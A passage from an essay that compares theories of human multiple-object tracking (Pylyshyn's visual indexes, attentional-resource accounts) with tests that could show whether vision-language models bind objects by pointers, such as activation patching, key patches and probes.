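At the end of the trial, the model outputs the marked items as the targets. It makes more errors with more targets because it updates each mark less often, which leaves more time for the marked item to move away and another item to come near.

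With these rules alone, the model managed only about half the speed that people could when items could cross, even with a single target. Ayare and Srivastava added a process that updates one mark at a time. It stores two successive positions of an item, predicts its next position, and starts the search there. The process updates the mark most at risk of confusion, which the model finds by dividing the distance to the nearest item by the distance to the second nearest. A ratio close to one means that the model could easily choose the wrong item. With this addition, the model matched people on a single target among crossing items but still fell short with two or more targets. Ayare and Srivastava accept that the added process amounts to one index, and they claim that one is enough.

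The marks have no names, so to answer questions about labels the model keeps a list of them in the order of the targets from left to right. Suppose the list is 1, 2, 3 and the two leftmost targets change places. The marks still pick out the right three items, but unless the model revises the list, it labels target 2 as 1 and target 1 as 2. If the model never revises the list, its labelling worsens over time as people's did in Pylyshyn's data. If it revises the list at every update, labelling is as good as tracking. The model fit Ayare and Srivastava's own data best when it revised the list at 40 per cent of updates, though people still labelled four or fewer targets better than the model did.

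The model only partly answers Pylyshyn and Storm. Ayare and Srivastava cite later evidence that visual attention jumps between places instead of sweeping across the space between them, and they reproduced the errors for one to five targets in the experiment with ten crosses. But they don't report simulating the experiment with four targets and four close neighbours, which was designed to make serial updating fail. At the 28 updates a second that fitted the ten-cross experiment, the model would return to each of four targets about every 143 milliseconds, no sooner than the fastest spotlight. It might still do better than the spotlight, because it can give priority to the targets it is most likely to lose.

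Whether the model lacks pointers depends on the definition. Ayare and Srivastava call tracking index-based if early vision tracks objects using location information that never becomes available to thought, and index-free if the cognitive system updates a represented location. As evidence for the index-free account, they cite an experiment by Scholl, Pylyshyn and Franconeri in which all the items vanished and all but one reappeared after 200 milliseconds. Viewers located the missing item better if it was a target. But an index would also let viewers find a target's location, so the result doesn't show that they use represented locations to track.

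A mark in the model is a location code that follows its item by continuity, whatever the item looks like, so by the standard of the previous section it is close to a pointer while the tracking lasts. Moving a mark to the nearest item also solves the correspondence problem for that item at that moment, but the model keeps no record of the solution, so there is no way to tell later which mark was which.

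### What an index theorist can reply

Ayare and Srivastava offer several ways to defend index theory. Indexes may need items to be more than four degrees apart to stay attached. Viewers can select individual items at that distance, but nobody has shown that this is enough for indexes. People might also use indexes for a few targets and a method like the model's for larger numbers, since they label a few targets better than the model does.

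Another reply, from Pylyshyn, is that indexes may work only inside the tracking mechanism. Each index could then stay on its own target throughout, and viewers would make labelling errors because they can't attach a number to an index. This explains the results, but indexes would lose much of the role Pylyshyn wanted for them. If nothing outside the tracking mechanism can use an index, it wouldn't help a viewer add a new fact to the record of the right object.

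A theorist could also say that indexes sometimes slip, even between items that are far apart. Brian Scholl objects that this deprives indexes of their purpose, which was to reliably link an object now to the same object earlier. The objection seems too strong, since a mechanism that usually keeps the link would still be useful. But the more often indexes slip, the harder it is to distinguish them from repeated matching by location.

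### Trackers without labels

Holcombe (2023), in *The Hemisphere-specific Processing Linking Visual Perception to Cognition*, argues that human trackers lack an essential feature of the pointers in a computer program, which is that the program keeps track of which pointer is which. A program can point a pointer at anything, but without this feature, a program that subtracts one number from another would sometimes subtract them in the wrong order. Vision also has to keep track of which shape is which when someone judges whether shape A is inside shape B, because A can be inside B without B being inside A.

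According to Holcombe, tracking is more like a "set" in the programming language Python, which records its members but not their order. People know which items are targets and where they are, but generally not which target is which or what features each one has. When asked to identify the targets, they tend to answer as if the identities had stayed at the starting positions. By the four criteria from the previous section, people separate a target from an identical nontarget, but they don't separate two identical targets in a way they can use in thought.

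Holcombe also argues that trackers may not be part of thought, because people can follow targets in the left half of the visual field almost independently of targets in the right half, whereas they can't do two long divisions at once. He suggests that tracking may consist of raised activity on the brain's maps of the visual field, which shifts in response to an attended object's motion. Such activity would come in degrees, unlike Pylyshyn's pointers, which are either on or off. Holcombe concedes that there is no direct evidence for this mechanism.

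He doesn't claim that people notice nothing about the objects they track. They can focus visual attention on a single target and update what they know about it, which makes it hard to measure how much the trackers contribute on their own. Focusing this way may also explain why people do better than chance at labelling.

Holcombe disputes a proposal from a 2022 paper by O'Reilly, Ranganath and Russin on how the brain represents structure. They suggested that indexes like Pylyshyn's could serve as slots for roles, such as chaser and chased, and that different contents could fill those slots. Understanding a sentence requires matching words to roles, because "goggles swim" and "swim goggles" contain the same words in different roles. If viewers can't tell their trackers apart, they can't use one for the chaser and another for the chased.

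Yu and Lau (2023), in *The Binding Problem 2.0*, ask whether vision and language share a set of indexes, but leave the question open. In their example, you see a yellow cat and a companion tells you it is naughty. A single index might connect to both "yellow" and "naughty", or vision and language might each have their own. Holcombe's argument counts against a shared set only if the visual indexes are the ones people use for tracking. Yu and Lau also draw on research into working memory, where people remember what each object looks like and the evidence is different.

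### When working memory loses its object

Visual working memory holds a few seen items ready for use and updates them as they change. In their 2025 review, *Visual working memory’s pointer system*, Balaban and Luria argue that it needs pointers to do this. Their reason is similar to the one Pylyshyn gave with the cube: an object's old features may not be enough to find its record in memory. They also interpret the failures to report identities as support for pointers, because a mechanism that follows objects without storing their features would leave viewers unaware of those features. This explains why people miss colour changes, but it is less convincing for labels, because a viewer who remembers the labels 1 to 4 only needs to pair them with the pointers.

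More direct evidence comes from experiments that break the link between an object and its record in memory. If that link is a pointer, breaking it should make the record inaccessible, even while the object's parts remain in view. A new record would then have to replace the old one, a process Balaban and Luria call resetting.

In one series of experiments, people watched moving shapes and reported any change of shape. They noticed nearly all the changes in shapes that stayed whole. When a shape split into two halves that moved apart, and one half changed at the same moment, they often missed the change. They noticed nearly all the changes that came a quarter of a second after the split. They also noticed changes in another, intact shape at the moment of the split, so the split hadn't merely distracted them.

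A brain signal called the contralateral delay activity supports the same interpretation. Electrodes on the scalp record it as a difference between the two sides of the brain, and it increases with the number of items a person holds in visual working memory. When a shape split into two halves, the signal dropped sharply and then rose to the level for two items. It should have risen steadily if memory had smoothly updated one shape to two halves. When the halves had different colours from the start, the signal did not drop and people had less trouble noticing changes. Balaban and Luria infer that each of these halves already had its own pointer before the split and kept it afterwards.

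Replacing an object has a similar effect. In several studies, a stationary polygon disappeared for 50 milliseconds, then came back alone, came back with a second polygon elsewhere, or was replaced by a different polygon in the same place. The signal dropped after the replacement but not after the addition. A pointer that only encoded a fixed location would have carried over to the new polygon. But the experimenters had told people to remember the new polygon instead of the old one, so some of the drop may reflect that instruction.

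The drop occurs when one object goes behind a screen and two come out, or when two go in and one comes out. Sudden change alone doesn't cause it, since remembered items can disappear for about a second without a drop. Surprise doesn't explain it either, because it persists after hundreds of repetitions.

A 2023 study by Balaban and colleagues separated the pointers from the contents of memory. Two coloured shapes moved separately, met, travelled together and parted. In one version they kept their colours, and in the other both turned black when they met. In both versions, the signal fell while the shapes travelled together, as if memory held them as one unit, and rose again after they parted. Only the black shapes produced a sharp drop before the rise. Balaban and Luria conclude that the coloured shapes kept two pointers throughout, even while memory stored them as a single unit. But Awh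 and Vogel treat the pointers and the stored units as the same thing, and hold that a pointer ties an item to the occasion when someone saw it.

Colour evidently affects how many pointers people assign, but the pointers needn't be descriptions, since a pointer can depend on a property without encoding it. The drop in the signal is also indirect evidence, as Balaban and Luria acknowledge, because it reflects what happens to the memories after a link breaks. In most of these experiments, people had to remember distinct shapes or colours. The experiments support the claim that people access their memory of an object through a link to that object, but they don't test whether such links could let people track two identical moving objects separately.

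## The objection that tracking depends on attentional load

Pylyshyn thought that visual indexes attach to objects automatically and then follow them without effort. If so, people should find four targets as easy to follow as one, provided they have at least four indexes. In fact they do worse as the task gets harder in almost any way, and many psychologists have concluded that tracking relies on visual attention instead. Their argument is roughly this:

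1. Visual indexes follow their targets without visual attention, and people have a fixed number of them, about four or five.
2. If people tracked with such indexes, a higher attentional load would not impair tracking until there were more targets than indexes.
3. A higher load impairs tracking even with two or three targets.
4. So people don't track with such indexes.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an index theorist has to reject one of them or accept that indexes need attention.

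### Speed, spacing and the number of targets

If people have a fixed set of independent indexes, their top tracking speed should stay the same as targets are added, up to the limit, and only then drop. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007), in *How many objects can you track?*, tested this with 16 identical circles that never came within four degrees of each other. For each number of targets from one to eight, each person adjusted the speed to find the highest at which they could follow all the targets for about five seconds.

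The highest speed at which people could follow the targets fell with every added target. A second target lowered it by 30 per cent. The decline was almost exactly linear in the logarithm of the number of targets, and the fitted line reached a speed of zero at about eight. People could follow one target at speeds at which they couldn't follow two, so the circles were not simply too fast to see. The highest speed also didn't drop suddenly after four or five targets, as one would expect if people had that many indexes and relied on a poorer kind of memory for any further targets.

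These results don't quite rule out independent indexes, because indexes might sometimes fail. Suppose each index has a 95 per cent chance of staying on its target, whatever the others do. A viewer with one target then succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but a viewer with four keeps all of them only 81 per cent of the time (0.95⁴). People looking for a speed at which they lose no targets would choose a slower one for four, even though the indexes share nothing. At that slower speed, each index should be slightly more likely to stay on its target. Alvarez and Franconeri had people track at their chosen speeds and then asked them about just one circle. Their answers were right about 94 per cent of the time, and accuracy did not differ significantly with the number of targets. This is some evidence for a shared resource, but each person did only ten such trials per number of targets, too few to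 detect a small difference.

A second experiment varied the spacing. Twelve people followed four of eight circles for 12 seconds, at 7 or 14 degrees a second, and then clicked on the four they thought were the targets. Someone who has really tracked C of n targets among m items, and guesses the rest, gets on average

C + (n − C)²/(m − C)

targets right. With three of four targets tracked among eight items, that is 3.2. Working backwards from the scores, Alvarez and Franconeri estimated how many targets people had tracked. When they reduced the minimum spacing from 4.67 to 0.67 degrees, the estimate fell from 3.6 to 3.3 at the slow speed and from 3.5 to 2.4 at the fast speed.

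Some researchers suggest that visual attention selects a small region around each target, and that the region has to be larger when there are more targets or when the targets move faster. A nontarget that enters the region can be mistaken for the target. Other researchers have argued that speed matters only because faster items come close to other items more often. But *Tracking a single fast-moving object exhausts attentional resources* reports experiments with widely separated objects, in which the highest speed at which participants could track two targets was much lower than for one.

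### What follows from noise alone

Some of these effects would appear in any tracker working from noisy measurements, with or without attention. Vul, Frank and colleagues (2009), in *Explaining human multiple object tracking as resource-constrained approximate inference*, built a model that estimates each object's position from such measurements and matches each measurement to an object. The model makes the best possible use of its information, so its mistakes come from uncertainty in the task. It still does worse when objects move faster or come closer together.

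A much simpler example in one dimension shows why. A target and an identical nontarget are a distance D apart. The tracker predicts where each should be and then takes two measurements, each of which differs from its prediction by a random error with standard deviation s. The more probable pairing is the one that keeps the two items in their predicted order. The tracker therefore swaps them whenever the errors reverse the order of the measurements, which happens with probability

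Φ(−D/(s√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Faster erratic motion makes positions harder to predict, which increases s.

| Distance between the items | Chance of a swap when s = 1 | Chance of a swap when s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 24.0% |

Halving the distance adds about 8 percentage points to the error rate when the motion is predictable and 16 when it is not. Alvarez and Franconeri likewise found that close spacing did more harm at the faster speed. So the premise that load can't affect indexes below the limit is too strong. An index that follows its object by continuity has to use measurements, and it will lose its object more often when they are less reliable.

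Noise alone doesn't explain why each added target lowers the speed limit so much. Vul and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between speed and number can only come from a flexible resource, which could be either memory or attention. In the simple example, suppose the tracker can take only R measurements a second and divides them among n targets. Each target then moves for n/R seconds between measurements. If the motion is a random walk, the variance of the prediction error grows in proportion to that time:

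s² = s₀² + v²n/R

Here s₀ is the error of a single measurement and v is proportional to the target's speed. To keep s the same with twice as many targets, v has to fall by a factor of √2, or 29 per cent. That is close to the 30 per cent that Alvarez and Franconeri measured between one target and two. The formula doesn't match their results at eight targets, where it still allows 35 per cent of the speed allowed for one target, while their fitted line is at about zero. But the formula shows how a shared supply of measurements can produce a trade-off between speed and number of targets without a fixed number of trackers.

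A fixed number of slots therefore seems to explain the limit poorly. The resource account also has a weakness, because it can fit almost any result if the resource can be divided in any proportion and each target's needs can vary from moment to moment. Holcombe finds no clear evidence for slots but adds that nobody knows whether people share a resource among the targets at once or move one or a few trackers quickly between them.

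### Separate capacities for left and right

The shared resource, if there is one, doesn't extend across the whole visual field. Chen, Howe and Holcombe (2013), in *Resource demands of object tracking and differential allocation of the resource*, measured the highest speed at which people could follow targets in the left or right half. Adding targets in the same half lowered this speed, but adding them in the opposite half had no significant effect. At slow speeds, a second target made little difference even in the same half.

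According to Holcombe, three studies found that the two halves of the visual field are at least 90 per cent independent, where full independence would mean that adding targets on one side doesn't impair tracking on the other. This makes it unlikely that extra targets impair tracking mainly because people have to try harder or remember more, since that would affect both sides. An index theorist could explain the result by proposing that each hemisphere of the brain has its own set of indexes, but this wouldn't explain why the number of targets people can track depends on the targets' speed.

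Alvarez, Gill and Cavanagh told people in advance which few places on a cluttered screen might contain the item they were looking for. People did much better when those places were divided between the two halves of the visual field than when all were in one half. When a colour marked the relevant items instead, dividing them between the halves gave no advantage. Holcombe takes this as evidence that selection by place uses the same hemisphere-specific process as tracking, whereas selection by colour is a separate process that covers the whole field. If he is right, people don't track by repeatedly applying a description such as "red", but they could still be using a description of the object's place and updating it as the object moves, rather than using a pointer.

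### Second tasks and brain signals

A more direct test of whether tracking needs attention is to give people a second task at the same time. In *Attentional costs in multiple-object tracking*, Tombu and Seiffert (2008) had people track four of eight identical dots and respond as quickly as possible to the pitch of a tone. They also made the tracking briefly harder, for instance by moving the dots towards each other, either during the tone task or after it. Harder tracking interfered with the tone task when the two coincided. Since both versions of a trial contained the same tasks, the interference must have come from doing the harder tracking and the tone task at once.

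*A common source of attention for auditory and visual tracking* lists studies, two of them by Fougnie and Marois, in which tracking interfered with other tasks. In some of the other studies, tracking disrupted choosing a response or thinking of words. Thinking of words has little to do with seeing, so the tasks seem to compete for some general capacity. Yet Holcombe describes tracking as surprisingly robust to second tasks, and other experiments found almost no interference between tracking and judging tones. A second task may also interfere with something other than the tracking itself, such as remembering the instructions or getting ready to answer.

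Brain signals can be used to measure attention during tracking. *EEG Correlates of Attentional Load during Multiple Object Tracking* (Sternshein, Agam and Sekuler, 2011) found that flashes on targets produced a larger scalp response than flashes on nontargets, and that the difference shrank as the number of targets rose from two to four. *Attentional facilitation of tracked targets limits multiple object tracking performance* (Andersen, Lemarchand and Adamian, 2019) found a similar decline with two, four and six targets among twelve items, in displays that were identical except for the starting cue.

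Speed, by contrast, reduced accuracy without weakening the brain's preference for targets over nontargets in Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026), *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*. Targets and nontargets flickered at different rates, which let the researchers separate the brain's responses to the two groups. People followed four of eight discs at three speeds between about 4 and 11 degrees a second, and the share of trials with all four targets correct fell from 97 to 82 per cent as speed rose. A second experiment kept the speed and the four targets the same but raised the total number of discs from 8 to 16. Accuracy on single discs fell from 86 to 77 per cent, and the preference for targets stayed constant or grew slightly.

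The kinds of load the argument groups together seem to work differently. More targets leave less attention for each one, while faster motion and more nontargets make the same amount of attention less likely to be enough. Adamian and colleagues compare attention to glue that holds each target to its representation in the brain. More targets make the glue thinner, and faster motion pulls harder against it. However, they analysed only trials with correct answers, so the measurements don't show what happened to attention when people lost a target. It is also possible that the stronger response to targets results from tracking them and doesn't help people track them.

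### Pylyshyn's reply

Pylyshyn could accept much of this evidence by giving attention a more limited role. On his later account, an index normally attaches to an object because something happens there, such as a flash. A viewer can also choose a target by moving visual attention to it, which makes the object stand out enough to capture an index. Once attached, the index follows the object without further attention.

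Pylyshyn and Annan (2006), in *Dynamics of target selection in Multiple Object Tracking (MOT)*, tested whether people can choose targets voluntarily. In their first experiment, eight rings carried the digits 1 to 8 for about a second, and participants had to follow rings 1 to 4 or rings 5 to 8 for five seconds after the digits disappeared. Participants identified 87.8 per cent of the targets, compared with 93.8 per cent when the targets flashed. Finding the digits requires searching the display, so people can evidently choose targets voluntarily, though with slightly lower accuracy.

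In a second experiment, four of the eight rings flashed, and people had to follow either those four or the other four. With 360 milliseconds of flashing, they identified 92.5 per cent of the flashed targets and 86.8 per cent of the unflashed ones. With 1,080 milliseconds, the scores were 93.6 and 93.0 per cent. Extra time helped only when people had to choose targets that hadn't captured their attention. They might have needed that time to withdraw attention from the flashing rings, so a third experiment used vertical lines for the targets and horizontal ones for the nontargets, or the reverse. Nothing drew attention to the nontargets first, but people again did worse than when only the targets had lines, and extra time again reduced the difference. In a fourth experiment, longer cues helped more when there were more targets, as we would expect if people moved their attention to the targets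 one by one.

These experiments support the claim that attention helps to assign indexes, but they hardly test whether attention maintains them. The strongest evidence on that point is that people tracked unflashed targets as well as flashed ones when they had enough time to select them. This suggests that how people select a target doesn't affect how well they track it afterwards, but that would also be true if attention held on to every target throughout the trial. Pylyshyn and Annan kept every trial to five seconds so that most errors would come from selection, and they concede that a more convincing test would vary the cue and the trial length independently.

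The tone experiment is harder for Pylyshyn to explain, because Tombu and Seiffert made tracking more difficult after people had chosen their targets and the dots were moving. He could say that people sometimes lose a target and need attention to find it again. Alvarez and Franconeri cite a 1994 paper in which Pylyshyn and his co-workers went further, proposing that attention refreshes indexes to overcome decay or interference. But if an index decays unless attention refreshes it, attention maintains the index, and Pylyshyn has given up the premise that indexes need no attention.

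### What remains of the pointer

One can give up that premise and still hold that tracking uses pointers. The four criteria for a pointer don't require that it use no resources, or that a system have a fixed number of them. A program may slow down when it has many pointers to rewrite, but they are still pointers. Alvarez and Franconeri themselves call their proposed mechanism a FLEX, for "flexibly allocated index". In one version, there can be any number of indexes, but each becomes less precise as the number grows. In another, a single index moves from target to target and leaves a placeholder at each.

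So the objection succeeds against indexes that are effortless and fixed in number, but it does not settle whether people track with some other kind of pointer. A viewer who tracked targets by updating descriptions of their locations would also do worse with more targets, higher speeds and closer spacing, as Ayare and Srivastava's model does. The version of FLEX with placeholders is very similar to that model.

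### Load and errors in neural networks

For a network, a drop in accuracy with more items is even less informative, because the softmax makes items compete for weight in every attention layer. Suppose a query gives its target a score that is higher than every other item's by an amount Δ, after the division by √d. With n items in all, the target's weight is

w = 1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

The index in the earlier nine-entry example gave disc A an advantage, Δ, of 4. With that advantage, the target gets 98 per cent of the weight when there are two items, 86 per cent when there are ten, and 36 per cent when there are a hundred. Keeping the weight at 90 per cent requires a Δ of 2.2 for two items and 6.8 for a hundred. The formula is the same whether Δ comes from an index or from a match with a description, so a language model or vision-language model that makes more mistakes with more items could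 be using either.

Adding targets reduces the attention weight on each one only if a single query has to find them all. If the network uses a separate query for each target, the targets don't compete for weight. A network may therefore have a tracking limit that depends on how it was trained to divide targets among queries, which is another reason not to expect its limits to resemble human ones.

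The kind of mistake is more informative than the number of mistakes. With keys that consist of content c and an index b, the weight of a wrong item j relative to the target t is

exp(−[q_c·(c_t − c_j) + q_b·(b_t − b_j)]/√d)

where q_c and q_b are the parts of the query that look for content and for an index. If the query uses only the index, the first term vanishes, and the network should mainly confuse the target with items whose indexes are similar. If it uses only content, the second term vanishes, and the network should confuse items that look alike, however different their indexes are.

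Suppose the target is a red disc, third in a row. A blue square is next to it, and another red disc and another blue square are far away. Let a difference in content, or a large difference in index, lower an item's score by 4 after the division by √d, and let a difference of one place lower it by 1. The weights are then:

| Item | Index only | Content only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: red disc | 71.2% | 49.1% | 97.5% |
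| Blue square next to it | 26.2% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Red disc far away | 1.3% | 49.1% | 1.8% |
| Blue square far away | 1.3% | 0.9% | under 0.1% |

A network that uses the index should make most of its mistakes on the neighbouring square, and one that uses a description should make them on the distant disc. A network that uses both should make few mistakes of either kind, so an experimenter may need a crowded or noisy input to see any pattern.

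The test works only if the experimenter varies resemblance and index separately. In ordinary pictures and texts, similar things often occur together, and confusing two neighbouring red discs would fit either account. Human tracking experiments have a similar limitation because their items all look the same. People confuse targets with nearby items, but these experiments can't show whether they would also confuse targets with distant look-alikes.

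The experimenter also needs to know which indexes are neighbours. If the index is an order in a text or a place in a picture, the neighbours are probably adjacent items. For moving objects, they depend on whether the network updates the index. A network that gives each object an index based on its starting place, and keeps that index as the object moves, should confuse objects that started close together, while one that keeps updating a location code should confuse objects that are close together now.

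In some index codes, such as the nine-entry example, every index is perpendicular to every other, so none has neighbours. A query that uses only the index then gives all the wrong items the same weight, and its mistakes would be spread evenly across them, whether or not they look like the target. An even spread would be evidence against tracking by description, but a network that had lost the target and was guessing would also produce it.

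## Interpretability tests that can tell the two apart

A network that nearly always answers correctly makes too few mistakes to learn much from. An experimenter can instead change its internal states and see how its answers change. Activation patching works best when the two inputs are chosen so that each thing a state might contain would lead to a different answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses strips of lettered panels, arranged so that the model names one letter if the patched state contains the request, another if it contains a pointer, and a third if it contains the answer.

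### A worked test with three coloured shapes

Suppose a network watches a short clip and then answers a question about its last frame. A circle, a square and a triangle enter one after another at the same point on the screen, and then move to their final places without touching. Their order of appearance gives each shape a history that neither its looks nor its final place reveals. Since they all enter at the same point, the network can't use their starting places instead of the order. The source clip and the target clip end like this:

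| Place | Source image | Target image |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Orange square, second to appear | Yellow circle, third to appear |
| Middle | Purple triangle, third to appear | Green square, first to appear |
| Right | Red circle, first to appear | Blue triangle, second to appear |

The source question is "What colour is the circle?", and the answer is red. The target question is "What colour is the background?", and the answer is grey. At one layer, the experimenter saves the residual stream at the last token of the source question and copies it into the same place in the target run.

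For the pointer, assume that the network gives index 1 to the first shape that appears in any clip, and that the index stays with the shape as it moves. The predictions are then:

| What the patched state holds | What it picks out in the target | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer: index 1 | The square, which appeared first | Green |
| Description: "circle" | The circle | Yellow |
| Location code: "right" | The triangle | Blue |
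| Finished answer: "red" | Nothing, since the network only has to say it | Red |
| Nothing that the network uses | The background | Grey |

The target question is about the background so that a failed patch doesn't look like one of the mechanisms. If it were about the triangle, for example, the answer "blue" could mean either that the patch carried a location or that it had no effect.

One pair of clips isn't enough, since the network might favour green, or whatever is in the middle. The experimenter needs many pairs with the colours, places and orders shuffled, and has to repeat the patch at every layer. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with rows of three coloured squares. The patched state carried a square's place in the row at some layers and its colour at later ones.

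The reply "green" is not conclusive evidence of a pointer. A transformer can usually read every frame of the clip when it answers, so it could go back to an early frame, find the shape that appeared first, and read its colour there without tracking it. The reply "blue" does not rule out a pointer either, because a location code that the network had kept updating would also indicate "right" by the last frame.

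To find out whether the network updates a location code, the experimenter can patch the code halfway through the clip. If the code is fixed, the network will name the colour of whichever shape ends up at the patched location, but if the network updates the code, it will name the colour of the shape that was there at the time of the patch. The test works only if the network carries a state forward from frame to frame. A transformer can't do that indefinitely, because each step forward uses up a layer. As *How VLMs Plan What's Next* points out, what one token computes at a layer reaches later tokens only at the next layer or above.

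Objects in a still image have no history, so the network can only index them by their layout, for example as "second from the left". An experimenter can separate these indexes from absolute positions by varying the gaps in a row of shapes, so that the second shape is near the left edge in one image and near the right edge in another. Still images can show whether a state is independent of content and distinguishes duplicates. But order in a row is still a kind of location, so they provide little evidence about whether the state would stay with an object that moved.

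### Patching queries, keys and values separately

Patching the whole residual stream shows what a state carries but not how an attention head uses it. To find that out, the experimenter can take only the head's queries, keys or values from the source run. With s for source and t for target, the three patches are

- query patch: softmax(q_s K_tᵀ/√d) V_t
- key patch: softmax(q_t K_sᵀ/√d) V_t
- value patch: softmax(q_t K_tᵀ/√d) V_s

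If a head at the last token of the question reads from the last frame, patching its query makes it look in the target image for whatever it was looking for in the source, so the predictions are the same as before.

With a key patch, the head matches the target's query against the source's keys, then reads the target's values wherever it finds a match. Suppose the target question is now "What colour is the circle?", and the answer is yellow. If the query describes a circle, it matches the key on the right, where the source has its circle, so the head reads the target's value there and returns blue. The circle appeared third in the target, so if the query holds its index, it matches the source's third shape, which is in the middle, and the head returns green. If the query holds the place "left", it still matches the left, and the answer stays yellow.

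| What the query holds | Query patch, asking about the background | Key patch, asking about the circle | Value patch, asking about the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index | Green | Green | Orange |
| Description | Yellow | Blue | Orange |
| Location | Blue | Yellow | Orange |

Patching the queries and keys together can't distinguish pointers from descriptions, because the head then has exactly the attention weights it had in the source run. It reads from the right and returns blue whether the query holds a pointer or a description.

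The value patch gives orange in every row because the head still finds the target's circle on the left but reads what the source has there. This patch shows what the head fetches. If the answer doesn't change, the head may be fetching something that is the same in both images, such as the place itself, for a later head to use. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* found both kinds of head. Patching the values left the answer unchanged for heads that find the right panel, and replaced it for heads that read the letter there.

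The choice of images can also separate these two jobs. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), Assouel, Campbell and Webb patched the outputs of single heads between images of two objects. In one condition, the source image showed the same objects with their places swapped. Patching a head that computes where the queried object is should change the answer, while patching a head that returns its colour should not, since the colour is the same. In the other condition, both places stayed the same but a new object replaced the queried one, which reversed the predictions.

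### Adding an index difference to the keys

If each key is the sum of a content part c and an index part b, an experimenter can try to change b and leave c alone. The difficulty is to find b, since only the sum is visible. Assouel and colleagues recorded the keys of objects at two places, A and B, in many images, and averaged the difference:

D = E[k_B − k_A] = (E[c_B] − E[c_A]) + (b_B − b_A)

If both places hold the same mixture of colours and shapes across the images, the average contents are equal and cancel, so D is the difference between the two indexes. Adding D to the key at A and subtracting it from the key at B gives

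k_A + D = c_A + b_B and k_B − D = c_B + b_A

so the two objects exchange indexes and keep their contents.

In the earlier nine-entry example, suppose red disc A and the blue disc swap indexes. A query with only the index now gives the blue disc 97 per cent of the weight. A query with both index and content gives it 88 per cent, even though the query describes a red disc. The swap doesn't affect a query with only content.

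The method comes from work on text. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models sentences that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the index differences for people and for countries and used them to exchange indexes. Two of their controls apply equally to images. As expected, exchanging the indexes of both the people and the countries restored the original answers, because each person's index again matched that of the original country. Adding random vectors of the same length had no effect, which was also expected.

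D also contains anything else the averaging doesn't cancel. When the objects are always at places A and B, D includes the difference between those places, so we can't tell from a successful exchange whether the network uses a location code or some other index. With the three-shape clips, the experimenter could average the difference between the first and second shapes to appear, using clips in which each appears equally often in every place, colour and shape. The difference between places would then cancel too, and a successful exchange would be much better evidence for a pointer.

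### Changing and duplicating the objects

To test whether a state gives access to an object's current properties, the experimenter can turn the target's green square black just before the last frame. A network that follows index 1 to the square's current colour should answer "black", while one that looks up the first shape in an early frame, or uses a colour it stored there, should answer "green". The experimenter can also change the property that the question mentions. If the target's circle becomes a star before the last frame, the description "circle" no longer fits anything in that frame, but patched indexes and location codes should work as before.

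An experimenter can imitate a change to an object in a still image by intervening between layers. Once the network has identified which object the question is about, the experimenter replaces the values that later heads read from that object with values from an image in which it has another colour. If the network gives the new colour, it was still using a pointer or a location code when it answered. If it gives the old one, it had already copied the colour before the replacement.

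Exact duplicates make a stricter test. Three identical black circles enter, and one of them flashes. They move around, then turn three different colours in the last frame, and the network must name the colour of the one that flashed. A description such as "black circle" fits all three, so a network that relied on such a description would be right only a third of the time. The experimenter then patches from two source clips that differ only in which circle flashed, as in the test suggested earlier for two red discs. Again, a changed answer would fit a network that tracks the circle's updated location as well as one that uses an index.

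A test can also require the same reply twice in a row. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, the model listed the letters in a strip of panels, and in some strips the next panel held the letter the model had just written. The model wrote the letter again in 95.8 per cent of those lists. If it kept track of its progress by the letters it had already written, it would have skipped that panel, so it seems to keep track by panel instead.

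### Attention maps and probes

An attention map shows a head's weights, which tell us where the head reads from but not why. In the source image, a head will put its weight on the same tokens whether its query matches index 1, a circle or the right-hand side. The map also leaves out the values, so a bright spot on the red circle doesn't show whether the head retrieved a colour, a position or nothing useful.

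Attention weight is also an unreliable guide to importance. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two experiments from 2019. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce the same predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most weight often made little difference, while removing tokens with little weight sometimes did great damage. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, patching the queries of 32 heads chosen by their causal effect redirected the answer in 74 per cent of cases. Two of the same researchers had earlier published a set of 100 heads chosen by where they attended, and patching the queries of those heads redirected the answer in 64 per cent.

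A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from an internal state h by computing Wh + b. If it succeeds on new examples, the state contains the information, but the network may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compared probing with patching in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the object tokens changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from these tokens, but patching them no longer changed the answer.

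A probe may succeed at layers where the model doesn't use the information. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on the full state of Chameleon-7B was accurate at every layer, but a causal intervention had by far its clearest effect around layer 5. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that information may be present in a form that no linear classifier can read, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. A more powerful probe might find it, but can also learn to compute the answer itself.

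A probe meant to detect pointers may also be reading location instead. For example, a probe trained to tell which of three shapes a network is following could get perfect accuracy from location alone if each shape was usually in its own part of the screen. Testing the probe on clips where the shapes end up elsewhere would reveal this, but it wouldn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. One way to find out is amnesic probing, which removes that information and checks whether the network gets worse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used this method and found that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the information matters for the task.

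### When the patch already contains the answer

A patch late in the network may only copy the source's answer. In the worked test, no shape in the target is red, so a reply of "red" shows that the patch copied the answer. If the target contained something red, the reply could also come from a pointer to it or from a description such as "the red one".

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) faced this problem in *Mixing Mechanisms*, which used sentences about who loves which food. When they patched a state from a source text into a language model's run on a target text, the model output the source's answer, for example "pie". Because "pie" also appeared in the target, the state could have held either the word itself or a pointer to it. They then changed the source's answer to "cod", which appeared nowhere in the target. The model did not output "cod", as one would expect if the state held a pointer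 that led nowhere. When they repeated the patch one layer later, where the model had already retrieved the answer, it did output "cod". This rules out the explanation that the model just doesn't output foods missing from its text.

### When location stands in for identity

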